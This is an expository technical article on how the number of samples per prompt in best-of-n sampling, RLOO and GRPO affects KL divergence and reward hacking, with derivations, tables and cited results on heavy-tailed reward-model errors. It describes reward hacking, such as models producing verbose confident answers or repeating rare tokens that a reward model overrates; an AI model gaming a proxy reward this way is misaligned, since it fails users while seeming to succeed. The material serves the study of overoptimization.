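# Samples per prompt and reward hacking: choosing n in best-of-n sampling and group size in RLOO and GRPO

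## What the number of samples per prompt controls

A language model generates text by random sampling, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. Several methods for improving these models draw multiple answers to one prompt, score each, and favour the ones that score highest. The simplest, best-of-n sampling, shows the user the top-scoring answer out of n and leaves the model unchanged. Other methods use the scores to train the model. One fine-tunes it on its own best answers. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are reinforcement-learning algorithms that raise the probability of answers scoring above the rest of their group and lower the probability of those scoring below it.

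Best-of-n sampling, RLOO and GRPO all require choosing how many answers to draw per prompt. Papers usually write this number as n for best-of-n sampling and as G, the group size, for RLOO and GRPO, though some write K or k. Drawing more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but also the chance of finding one that scores well without being good. A procedure that favours high scores will favour that answer too.

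### Proxy reward and true reward

No formula measures whether a summary is clear or a piece of advice is helpful, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to give answers a score. Human labellers look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the usual next step, which is to train the reward model as a binary classifier on those pairs. The standard assumption, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive from older work on human choice, is that the gap between two scores sets the probability of a preference:

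P(labeller prefers answer a to answer b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If two answers have equal scores, labellers should prefer each one half the time, and if one answer leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the predicted preferences. A score therefore means little except in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

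The proxy reward is the score that a procedure optimizes. It may come from a reward model or an automatic check, such as a program that compares a final number with the known solution. The true reward is the quality that the proxy stands for. Nobody can observe it directly at scale, so experiments often substitute a larger "gold" reward model or a stricter check.

A reward model can score a less useful answer higher even on simple questions. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer is "about nine minutes for a firm yolk". Another is four confident paragraphs on altitude and egg size, with the cooking time somewhere in the third. If labellers tended to prefer thorough-looking answers, the reward model may well score the second one higher, although the first serves the user better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives verbose, confident-sounding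 answers as a typical example. It also describes a stranger case, in which models repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which they build text) because some accident of reward-model training made those tokens score well.

A hack is an answer that the proxy rewards even though it fails the real task. Reward hacking is the larger pattern in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls. Studies of reward models often call it overoptimization. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may get higher proxy scores on new prompts too, but the proxy doesn't quite measure success at the real task.

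### Measuring how far a model has moved

Reward hacking is a matter of degree, so researchers need some measure of optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure shifts a model toward high proxy reward. The gain in proxy reward is one such measure. Another is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the optimized model with the reference model, the model as it stood before optimization. In words, take an answer that the optimized model generates, ask how many times more likely that answer has become, take the logarithm, and average over all the answers the optimized model might generate. Zeng and colleagues write it as a sum over the possible answers y:

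KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the optimized model, and π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model. Natural logarithms give the result in nats.

For example, a reference model might give each of two possible answers to a question half the time. If optimization moves the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence would be zero if the model were unchanged, and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if it always gave the first answer.

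The KL divergence depends heavily on how likely an answer was to begin with. Raising an answer's probability from 50% to 99% gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, while raising it from 1% to 50%, also an increase of 49 percentage points, gives 1.61 nats. Making a rare answer common produces a large divergence whether the answer is a brilliant solution or a hack, so KL divergence measures how far the model has moved but not whether it has improved.

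For a real model, the sum would run over every text the model could produce. These are too many to enumerate, so training software estimates the sum from samples. In the version described in Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library TRL, the software computes the logarithm of the ratio between each token's two probabilities and adds these up for each sampled answer.

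### The four procedures

Best-of-n sampling happens at run time, when the user is waiting for a reply:

1. Draw n answers to the user's prompt.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so it exerts optimization pressure only while it is in use. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of some chat products use related techniques that apply extra computation to each query.

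Fine-tuning on the best of n moves the same selection into training. Papers also call it rejection sampling, and one well-known version goes by the name RAFT:

1. Choose a set of training prompts and draw n answers to each.
2. Score every answer.
3. Keep the top-scoring answer to each prompt.
4. Train the model to reproduce the kept answers, with the loss function of ordinary instruction tuning.
5. If desired, start again from the newly trained model.

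A variant of the third step pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall, instead of keeping the best answer to each prompt. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, both rules keep five of the twenty answers, but the pooled rule keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Under the pooled rule, n alone doesn't determine how selective the procedure is on any one prompt. The result also depends on comparing scores across prompts, which the reward model wasn't directly trained to do by its preference data.

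RLOO keeps every answer and gives each one a weight, the advantage, which can be positive or negative. In reinforcement learning a sampled answer is also called a rollout. One update runs as follows:

1. Draw G answers to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
2. Score each answer, and subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model (a coefficient β times the KL estimate for that answer). The result is the reward rᵢ.
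3. Compute each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the mean of the others:

   Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

4. Change the weights so that each answer becomes more or less probable, in proportion to its advantage.
5. Draw fresh answers from the updated model and repeat.

GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, follows nearly the same loop:

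1. Draw G answers to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
2. Score each answer to get rᵢ.
3. Compute each answer's advantage relative to the whole group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / (standard deviation of all G rewards)

4. Update the weights as in RLOO, with a clip that limits how much any one update can gain by changing a probability. If the developer wants a KL penalty, it enters here as a separate term in the loss.
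5. Draw fresh answers from the updated model and repeat.

The division in the third step is optional in current software. It changes the relative weight of each prompt in an update, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation warns that it may bias training according to question difficulty.

The first prompt in Lambert's example has four answers, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If we ignore the KL penalty, the RLOO baseline for the first answer is the mean of the other three rewards, 0.33, so the advantage is 0.7 − 0.33 = 0.37. GRPO subtracts the group mean, 0.425, from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.222, so the advantage is 0.275 / 0.222 = 1.24.

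| Proxy reward | Best-of-4 | Fine-tuning on the best of 4 | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | show to user | train on it | +0.37 | +1.24 |
| 0.3 | discard | discard | −0.17 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | discard | discard | +0.10 | +0.34 |
| 0.2 | discard | discard | −0.30 | −1.01 |

(The GRPO column follows the code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, which calls PyTorch's standard deviation function and adds 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero. By default that function divides the squared deviations by G − 1. Dividing by G instead would make the first advantage 1.43.)

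Within this group, the GRPO advantages are the RLOO advantages multiplied by about 3.4. The selection methods don't train on the answers that scored 0.5 and 0.2. RLOO and GRPO use both, slightly raising the probability of the 0.5 answer and lowering that of the 0.2 answer almost as strongly as they raise that of the best answer.

### Three things the number can change

In best-of-n sampling, n sets how strictly the procedure selects. If no two answers tie, the selected answer ranks on average at the 80th percentile of the model's own answers by proxy score with n = 4, at the 94th with n = 16 and above the 98th with n = 64. Increasing n moves the output further into the tail of high proxy scores, although the KL divergence grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of n. n plays the same role in fine-tuning on the best answer to each prompt, since the training set consists of best-of-n outputs.

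Group size does not work that way. In a group of 64, as in a group of 4, something like half of the answers will usually get a positive advantage, and none of them is singled out as the winner. For RLOO one can say more. Because each answer's baseline comes only from the other answers, the estimate of the update is unbiased, as Ahmadian and colleagues and Lambert both explain. On average, the update therefore points in the same direction with the same strength whatever G is. A larger group gives a more accurate estimate of it. (The division by the standard deviation means that this holds only approximately for GRPO.)

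G does change how noisy the comparison is. If the model answers a prompt correctly half the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal baseline is 0.5. With G = 2, the RLOO baseline is the reward of the one other answer, so it is always off by 0.5. With G = 8, it averages seven rewards and its typical error falls to about 0.19. With G = 64, the typical error is about 0.06. A larger G also averages the update over more answers, which reduces the noise further.

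*Learning Without Critics?* (2025), a study of GRPO in classical control tasks, starts from the hypothesis that larger groups steady the baseline but leave fewer updates for the same amount of experience. With language models, the tradeoff is often between answers per prompt and the number of prompts. A budget of 64 rollouts per update allows eight answers to each of eight prompts, or four answers to each of sixteen. Raising G therefore requires either more rollouts or fewer prompts per update, and either change can itself affect the result.

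Small groups can also bias the estimate of how hard a prompt is. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, and a group of eight samples contains one correct answer. The group's mean reward is 0.125, far above the long-run mean of 0.01, so the problem looks easier than it is, and GRPO gives the correct answer less credit than its rarity justifies. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes this error and the corresponding one on easy prompts, where a rare wrong answer gets too small a penalty.

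The group size also determines how likely a rare answer is to be sampled at all. An answer that the model gives with probability q appears at least once among G samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^G. If q is 1%, this probability is 2% with two samples, 8% with eight, 15% with sixteen and 47% with sixty-four. An update can directly reinforce only answers that the model has sampled. The same formula applies to rare correct solutions and rare hacks, so a larger group can help training on hard problems but can also make a hack appear sooner.

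A sampled answer contributes to the reward part of the update only if the rewards in its group differ, because identical rewards make every advantage zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, a success probability of p and a group size of G, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that all the rewards are the same as p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, that chance is 66% when G = 4, 43% when G = 8 and 19% when G = 16. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with such rewards, a prompt contributes most to the update when half its answers are right.

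Best-of-n sampling can also find a hack by chance, but it selects the hack immediately. Suppose a model produces a hack 1% of the time, and the hack outscores every honest answer. With n = 64, the hack appears in 47% of the sets of samples and is selected whenever it appears, so users see it 47% of the time. In RLOO or GRPO with G = 64, the hack also appears in 47% of the groups for that prompt. When it does, one update usually raises its probability only slightly, by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate, and the next update samples from a model slightly more likely to produce it. How much the hack's probability eventually rises depends on the number of updates and any KL penalty at least as much as on G.

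In best-of-n, the number of samples per prompt mainly controls how strict selection is. In group-based training, it mainly affects noise and the discovery of rare answers. A setting of 16 therefore need not mean the same optimization pressure in both. For a given model and reward model, n determines the pressure in best-of-n, but group size is only one of several settings that affect it in RLOO or GRPO, so a developer cannot infer the pressure from group size alone.

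### Default settings in current software

The default group sizes in common training libraries are small. TRL sets G to 8 for GRPO, according to Hugging Face, and to 2 for RLOO, where each answer's baseline is then one other answer. Tunix uses 2 for GRPO, as its *Reinforcement learning (RL)* page shows. In verl, the setting defaults to 1 and is shared with algorithms that need no group. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page tells users to raise it, since a single answer can't be compared with others.

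Published recipes tend to use more samples per prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces the settings for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which use 16. For fine-tuning on selected answers, Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more.

TRL's RLOO and GRPO trainers also have different default KL penalties, with β = 0.05 for RLOO and β = 0 for GRPO. A developer who switches from RLOO to GRPO with default settings therefore both quadruples the group size and removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and could easily attribute the effects of removing the penalty to the larger group.

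## Calculating how far best-of-n moves a model

To measure the KL divergence of a trained model, one has to sample answers and compare their probabilities before and after training. For best-of-n sampling, a short formula gives an upper limit before anyone runs the model:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The limit depends only on n. It is almost equal to the true divergence for long and varied answers, but can be several times too high for short or repetitive ones.

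### Deriving the formula

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the model has so many possible answers that no two samples are ever identical or tied in score. Rank the answers by proxy reward and let u be an answer's quantile, meaning the share of the model's output that scores lower. An answer at u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model would write. One random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so u has a uniform distribution with density 1, whatever scale the reward model uses. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe this mapping as a standard assumption in the theory of alignment. The rest is calculus:

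1. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n.
2. The derivative of u^n is n·u^(n−1), so this is the density of the selected answer's quantile.
3. Because the original density is 1, n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at quantile u. With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely, and answers at the median become half as likely.
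4. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers:

   KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

5. The last integral equals −1/n, which leaves ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The term ln n is the logarithm of the largest possible factor. The subtracted term, which is never more than 1, is there because most selected answers fall somewhat short of the top.

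| n | ln n − (n − 1)/n, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 multiplies the sampling cost by sixty and adds only about 4.1 nats.

The derivation doesn't depend on what the scores mean. Returning the worst of 64 answers instead of the best would give the same 3.17 nats. Ranking answers by an arbitrary number computed from their letters would too, although this second method would leave true reward roughly unchanged. The formula therefore measures how far the model moves, but not whether true reward rises or falls. A plot of KL against n doesn't show the hacking threshold, the value of n beyond which true reward falls.

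### Why the formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true divergence never exceeds the formula's value. Researchers had long treated the formula as exact, and the paper cites six earlier papers that did so, including early studies of reward-model overoptimization.

The error comes from assuming that no two samples are identical. If a model gives one answer 20% of the time, that answer takes up an interval 0.2 wide on the quantile scale, say from 0.7 to 0.9. Best-of-n returns it whenever the highest draw lands in that interval, which happens with probability 0.9^n − 0.7^n. The integral counts a draw at 0.89 as a larger shift than a draw at 0.71, even though both are the same text. Beirami and colleagues compute this overcount for each answer, show that it is never negative, and add up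 the overcounts to get the total error.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound from the data-processing inequality, under which passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The proof also covers reward models that give different answers the same score. The formula is exact if the model has infinitely many answers, each with its own score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution. A model with a maximum answer length has only finitely many answers, so the formula is at least slightly too high for any n above 1.

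Beirami and colleagues' simplest example is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half, of which the reward model prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 1/2^n. The divergence is then

KL = ln 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

With n = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. With n = 16, the model returns the better answer almost every time, so the divergence is close to its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, even though the output hardly changes between the two.

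### When the error matters

Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Suppose the answers are 100 tokens long and the model never gives any token a probability above 0.8. Then δ is at most 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion, and with n = 1,000 the error is at most about 0.0004 nats. The formula can be used without correction for essays, long explanations and most code.

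This bound is loose. With 10,000 equally likely answers and n = 100, it allows an error of almost 2 nats, but the actual error is below 0.0001. In numerical tests with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely answers, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula stayed close to the true divergence while n was well below the number of answers. The true divergence levelled off once n reached about that number.

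A bound in the other direction shows when the error must be large. Let ε be the reference model's probability of the highest-scoring answer, and let s = 1 − (1 − ε)^n be the chance that this answer turns up among n samples. The error is then at least

s · ( ln(nε/s) − (n − 1)/n ) − (n − 1)(1 − ε)^n · ln(1 − ε)

For large n this grows roughly as ln(nε), without limit. If the top answer has a probability of 10% and n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats, which is at least 0.88 too high, so the true divergence is at most 2.29 nats. More samples can't raise it past ln(1/ε), or 2.30 nats, which is the divergence when best-of-n always returns the top answer.

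This is to be expected with short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice tests. Beirami and colleagues tried four hand-picked prompts on a version of Gemma 2, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model. For the two prompts with the least varied answers, one of which asked for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. The reward in this test was the answer's log-probability, so the top-scoring answer was also the most probable one, which tends to make the error large. But they saw similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead. A low sampling temperature should have the same effect, because it concentrates probability on fewer answers.

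Tied scores cause the same error even if every text is different. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p. If the software breaks ties at random or keeps the earliest tied answer, best-of-n makes passing answers more common without favouring any of them. The divergence is then the same as for a model with only two answers, "pass" and "fail", and it can't exceed ln(1/p). For p = 10% and n = 16, it is 1.42 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. Reward models that store their scores at low numerical precision also produce ties.

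The true divergence can level off and then rise again. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model has five possible answers. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. By n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common answers, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats. It stays near that level until n is large enough for the rare answer to appear, and by n = 10,000 it has reached 5.7 nats. If the rare answer were a hack, a developer would be wrong to conclude from the flat stretch that more samples were harmless.

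### Estimating the true divergence

For cases in which the formula is loose, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the reference model's probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. Call this probability ε, and again let s = 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The estimate is

d = (1 − s) · ( ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ) + s · ln(s/ε)

One computes d for each selected answer and averages the results. The expression for d comes from repeating the original integral, but treating the returned answer as a single block of width ε at the top of the quantile scale. When nε is tiny, d is almost equal to ln n − (n − 1)/n, and when nε is large, it approaches ln(1/ε). In the two-answer example with n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64.

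Beirami and colleagues prove that d always lies between zero and the formula's value, so it never overestimates the divergence by more than the formula does. They conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases.

Because d has a limited range, its standard deviation is at most half the formula's value. With n = 64 and one selected answer for each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is at most 0.05 nats. Small test sets are less reliable if a rare answer has the top score, because d then depends heavily on whether that answer appeared.

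Blockwise best-of-n needs a different calculation. This variant draws n continuations of, say, 20 tokens, keeps the best, and repeats from there until the answer is complete. Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is at most the formula's value multiplied by the average number of blocks. With n = 4 and ten blocks, the limit is 6.4 nats, about the same as for ordinary best-of-n with n near 1,600. Reporting only "n = 4" would badly understate how far the procedure can move the output.

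### The win rate

Many papers plot KL divergence against the win rate, the probability that an optimized answer outscores a fresh answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half a win. For best-of-n, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). If we draw n + 1 answers from the reference model, give n to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent is the best one time in n + 1. The maximum win rate is therefore 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64.

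Ties and repeated answers lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most (n − 1)δ/2, and that its limit as n grows is at least half the probability of the top answer. In the two-answer example, the win rate never gets past 75%, because half the time the reference model also gives the better answer and ties.

This calculation uses the same reward model to pick the answers and to judge which answer wins. A win rate of 98.5% at n = 64 therefore follows from arithmetic, whether the reward model is excellent or useless. A win rate by human judges or a separate gold reward model has to be measured, because n/(n + 1) doesn't predict it.

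### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

For a given limit on KL divergence, the answer distribution with the highest average proxy reward is an exponential tilting of the reference model. To get it, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's proxy reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β gives a higher average reward and a larger divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model toward this distribution. Nobody can sample from it exactly with a real language model, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer.

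Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at reward quantile u by n·u^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n − 1) ln u). It is therefore exactly the optimal tilt for a different reward, ln u. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) makes the more general point that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback after a particular order-preserving change to the reward.

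*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for single-step outputs with no ties, the match is exact for the original reward only when the scores have a hard maximum and an exponential tail below it. Real reward models are unlikely to produce exactly that score distribution, so it matters how much best-of-n loses with others.

We can calculate the loss directly for two simple reward distributions. If the goal is to maximize the win rate, the reward is the quantile u itself, and we compare best-of-n with the best tilt of a uniform distribution. If the scores are normally distributed, the largest possible gain at a given KL divergence is √(2·KL) standard deviations. The table gives both comparisons, assuming no ties.

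| n | Win rate, best-of-n | Highest win rate at the same KL | Gain in normal scores, best-of-n (standard deviations) | Largest gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n is almost impossible to improve on when measured by win rate. When scores are normally distributed, it gets 91% of the largest possible gain at n = 4 and 94% at n = 1,000. Mroueh proves that the square-root ceiling applies to every optimization method as long as extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution (sub-Gaussian tails), because the ceiling depends only on the scores of the reference model's own answers. Best-of-Poisson, a variant by Khalaf and colleagues that draws a random number of samples, comes within 0.007 nats of the optimum for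 uniform scores.

Some other ways of picking from random samples have a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same divergence. Suppose a developer keeps drawing until an answer passes a fixed score threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share w of answers passes, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At a divergence of 0.64 nats, this method's win rate is about 74%, compared with 80% for best-of-4.

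More general theorems exist, but they rest on strong assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that picks each token independently, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. It proves that if n grows exponentially with the length of the answer, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal tilt shrinks to zero as answers get longer. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would need about 22,000 samples. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, though the reward must still break down into local pieces. Neither version covers a reward model that scores an answer as a whole.

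Yang and colleagues' numerical results are probably more informative for ordinary values of n. They used randomly generated models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimal tilt for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten, the gap was below 0.5 nats, which is not negligible for so few outputs.

There is also some evidence that best-of-n changes little besides the score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* reports an experiment with n = 8 on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, in which best-of-n had a high win rate and barely changed the average length of answers. A reward model that favoured length would probably cause a larger change.

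All these results concern proxy reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that how well best-of-n works depends critically on the quality of the proxy. A method can gain the most proxy reward per nat even when the highest-scoring answers are hacks.

### Comparing the figure with a trained model's

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can carry different risks of reward hacking at the same KL divergence, though researchers often plot them on the same KL axis. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model, a limit that training doesn't have. With a divergence of 3.17 nats, a trained model could give 30% of its probability to a hack that the reference model produced once in 300,000 answers. Best-of-64 has the same divergence and would return that hack at most once in about 4,700 answers.

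The difference is greatest when a few answers have enormous scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the scores are heavy-tailed, average proxy reward can become arbitrarily large within any KL limit, however small. The paper then uses the Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that penalizes large increases in probability more severely, to show that best-of-n's proxy gain grows no faster than a power of ln n for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

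### Reporting the KL divergence of a best-of-n run

1. State n, the reference model and the sampling settings. The formula measures distance from the distribution that the samples came from, so for answers drawn at temperature 0.7 the reference is the model at temperature 0.7.
2. Compute ln n − (n − 1)/n and label it an upper bound. For blockwise selection, multiply it by the average number of blocks, and skip the next two steps, which apply only to selection among whole answers.
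3. In each set of n samples, count the pairs with equal scores, including identical texts, and average the count over prompts. It follows from a sharper form of Beirami and colleagues' bound that the formula is too high by at most four times the expected count. An average of 0.01 tied pairs per set would mean an error of about 0.04 nats at most, and the formula will do.
4. If ties are common, find the reference probability of each selected answer by adding up its token log-probabilities, and report the average of d. Where different texts share a score, use their combined probability as ε. For a pass-or-fail check, estimate the pass rate p for each prompt and use the exact two-outcome value: (1 − p)^n · (n − 1) · ln(1 − p) + s · ln(s/p), with s = 1 − (1 − p)^n.
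5. Give the spread across prompts as well as the average, since a test set that mixes essays with one-word answers may contain divergences of 3 nats and of nearly zero.
6. Report true reward at the same n, from human judges, a gold reward model or a stricter check, and say which judge any win rate refers to.

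## Predicting whether true reward will rise or fall as n grows

The KL formula for best-of-n doesn't depend on how good the reward model is, so predicting true reward requires an assumption about the reward model's errors. Under the simplest assumption, independent Gaussian noise, true reward rises with every increase in n. It can fall if the errors have heavy tails, or if their size depends on how good the answer is.

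### Independent Gaussian noise

Suppose that, across a model's answers to one prompt, the proxy reward S is the true reward R plus noise Z, where R and Z are independent and normally distributed.

1. By independence, Var(S) = Var(R) + Var(Z), and the covariance of R and S is Var(R).
2. For normal variables, the average of R at a given S is a straight line with slope Cov(R, S)/Var(S). An answer that scores s points above average is therefore better than average by s × Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(Z)), on average.
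3. Best-of-n looks only at S. Once we know the winner's score, the fact that it won tells us nothing more about its true reward. The average gain in true reward is therefore the same share of the average gain in proxy reward:

   share of the proxy gain that is real = Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(Z))

The table applies this share to the earlier gains for normal scores (1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 standard deviations for n = 4, 16 and 64). It sets the variance of true reward to 1 and compares two noise levels.

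| n | Proxy gain, noise variance 1 | True gain (one half) | Proxy gain, noise variance 3 | True gain (one quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 4.69 | 1.17 |

Selecting answers with the noisier reward model produces a larger gain in proxy reward but a smaller gain in true reward. The share of the proxy gain that is real equals the squared correlation between proxy and true reward among answers to the same prompt, so a developer can estimate it from a modest set of answers that have both scores.

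True reward never falls in this model, because it makes up the same share of the proxy gain at every n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same identity and concludes that if a measured curve turns down, as it did in the paper's experiments, something other than independent Gaussian noise must be contributing.

The Gaussian assumption is stronger than necessary. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that true reward never falls with n if the noise is independent and the logarithm of its density is concave. Normal, logistic and Laplace noise all qualify, and the true reward can have any distribution over a bounded range. A fall therefore requires noise of a different shape, or noise that depends on the answer.

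### Heavy-tailed errors

An answer with a very high score may be excellent, or it may be ordinary with a large error in its score. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model adds independent noise. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good:

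| Proxy score | Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1) | Laplace noise (scale 1) | Student's t noise (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A good answer scores 10 if its error is 9, and a bad one scores 10 if its error is 10. With Gaussian noise, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly good. With Laplace noise, whose tails shrink exponentially, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely however high the score is. With Student's t noise, whose tails shrink only as a power of the error, the ratio is 1.5 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality.

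Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded true reward and independent noise. As n grows, average true reward approaches its maximum under Gaussian noise and levels off below the maximum under Laplace noise. Under heavy-tailed noise, it returns to the unoptimized model's average, so if any n does better than a single random answer, some finite n is best.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had proved a similar result for a slightly different procedure, which accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed in their sense if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. They show that if the error is independent and somewhat more regular than that definition requires, and if its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, then raising the threshold brings average true reward back to where it started.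 They call it catastrophic Goodhart when proxy reward grows without limit and true reward ends up no higher than the base model's. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.)

Kwa and colleagues also tested best-of-n on synthetic numbers. They drew true reward from a normal distribution or a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. They added independent errors from five distributions, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 where one exists. They varied n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials.

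| Error distribution | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | rises throughout |
| Lognormal | rises, then declines from an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | rises, then declines from an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | the same with normal true reward; with t-distributed true reward, the peak comes near the end of the range |
| Lévy | never rises much above the starting level |

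In ordinary samples, most of the variation in these proxy scores comes from true reward. With a standard deviation of 2 for true reward and 1 for the error, 80% of the proxy gain would be real at every n under the Gaussian formula. A good overall correlation therefore doesn't rule out true reward declining at larger n. The peak locations are approximate because the experiment used only 100 trials.

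One of the declining cases doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It has lognormal error and t-distributed true reward, and because a lognormal tail is lighter than any power-law tail, the highest scores would eventually come from excellent answers. But this would happen only at values of n too large to run, and true reward still declined in the tested range. The theorem's limit is therefore a poor guide to what happens between n = 4 and n = 1,000.

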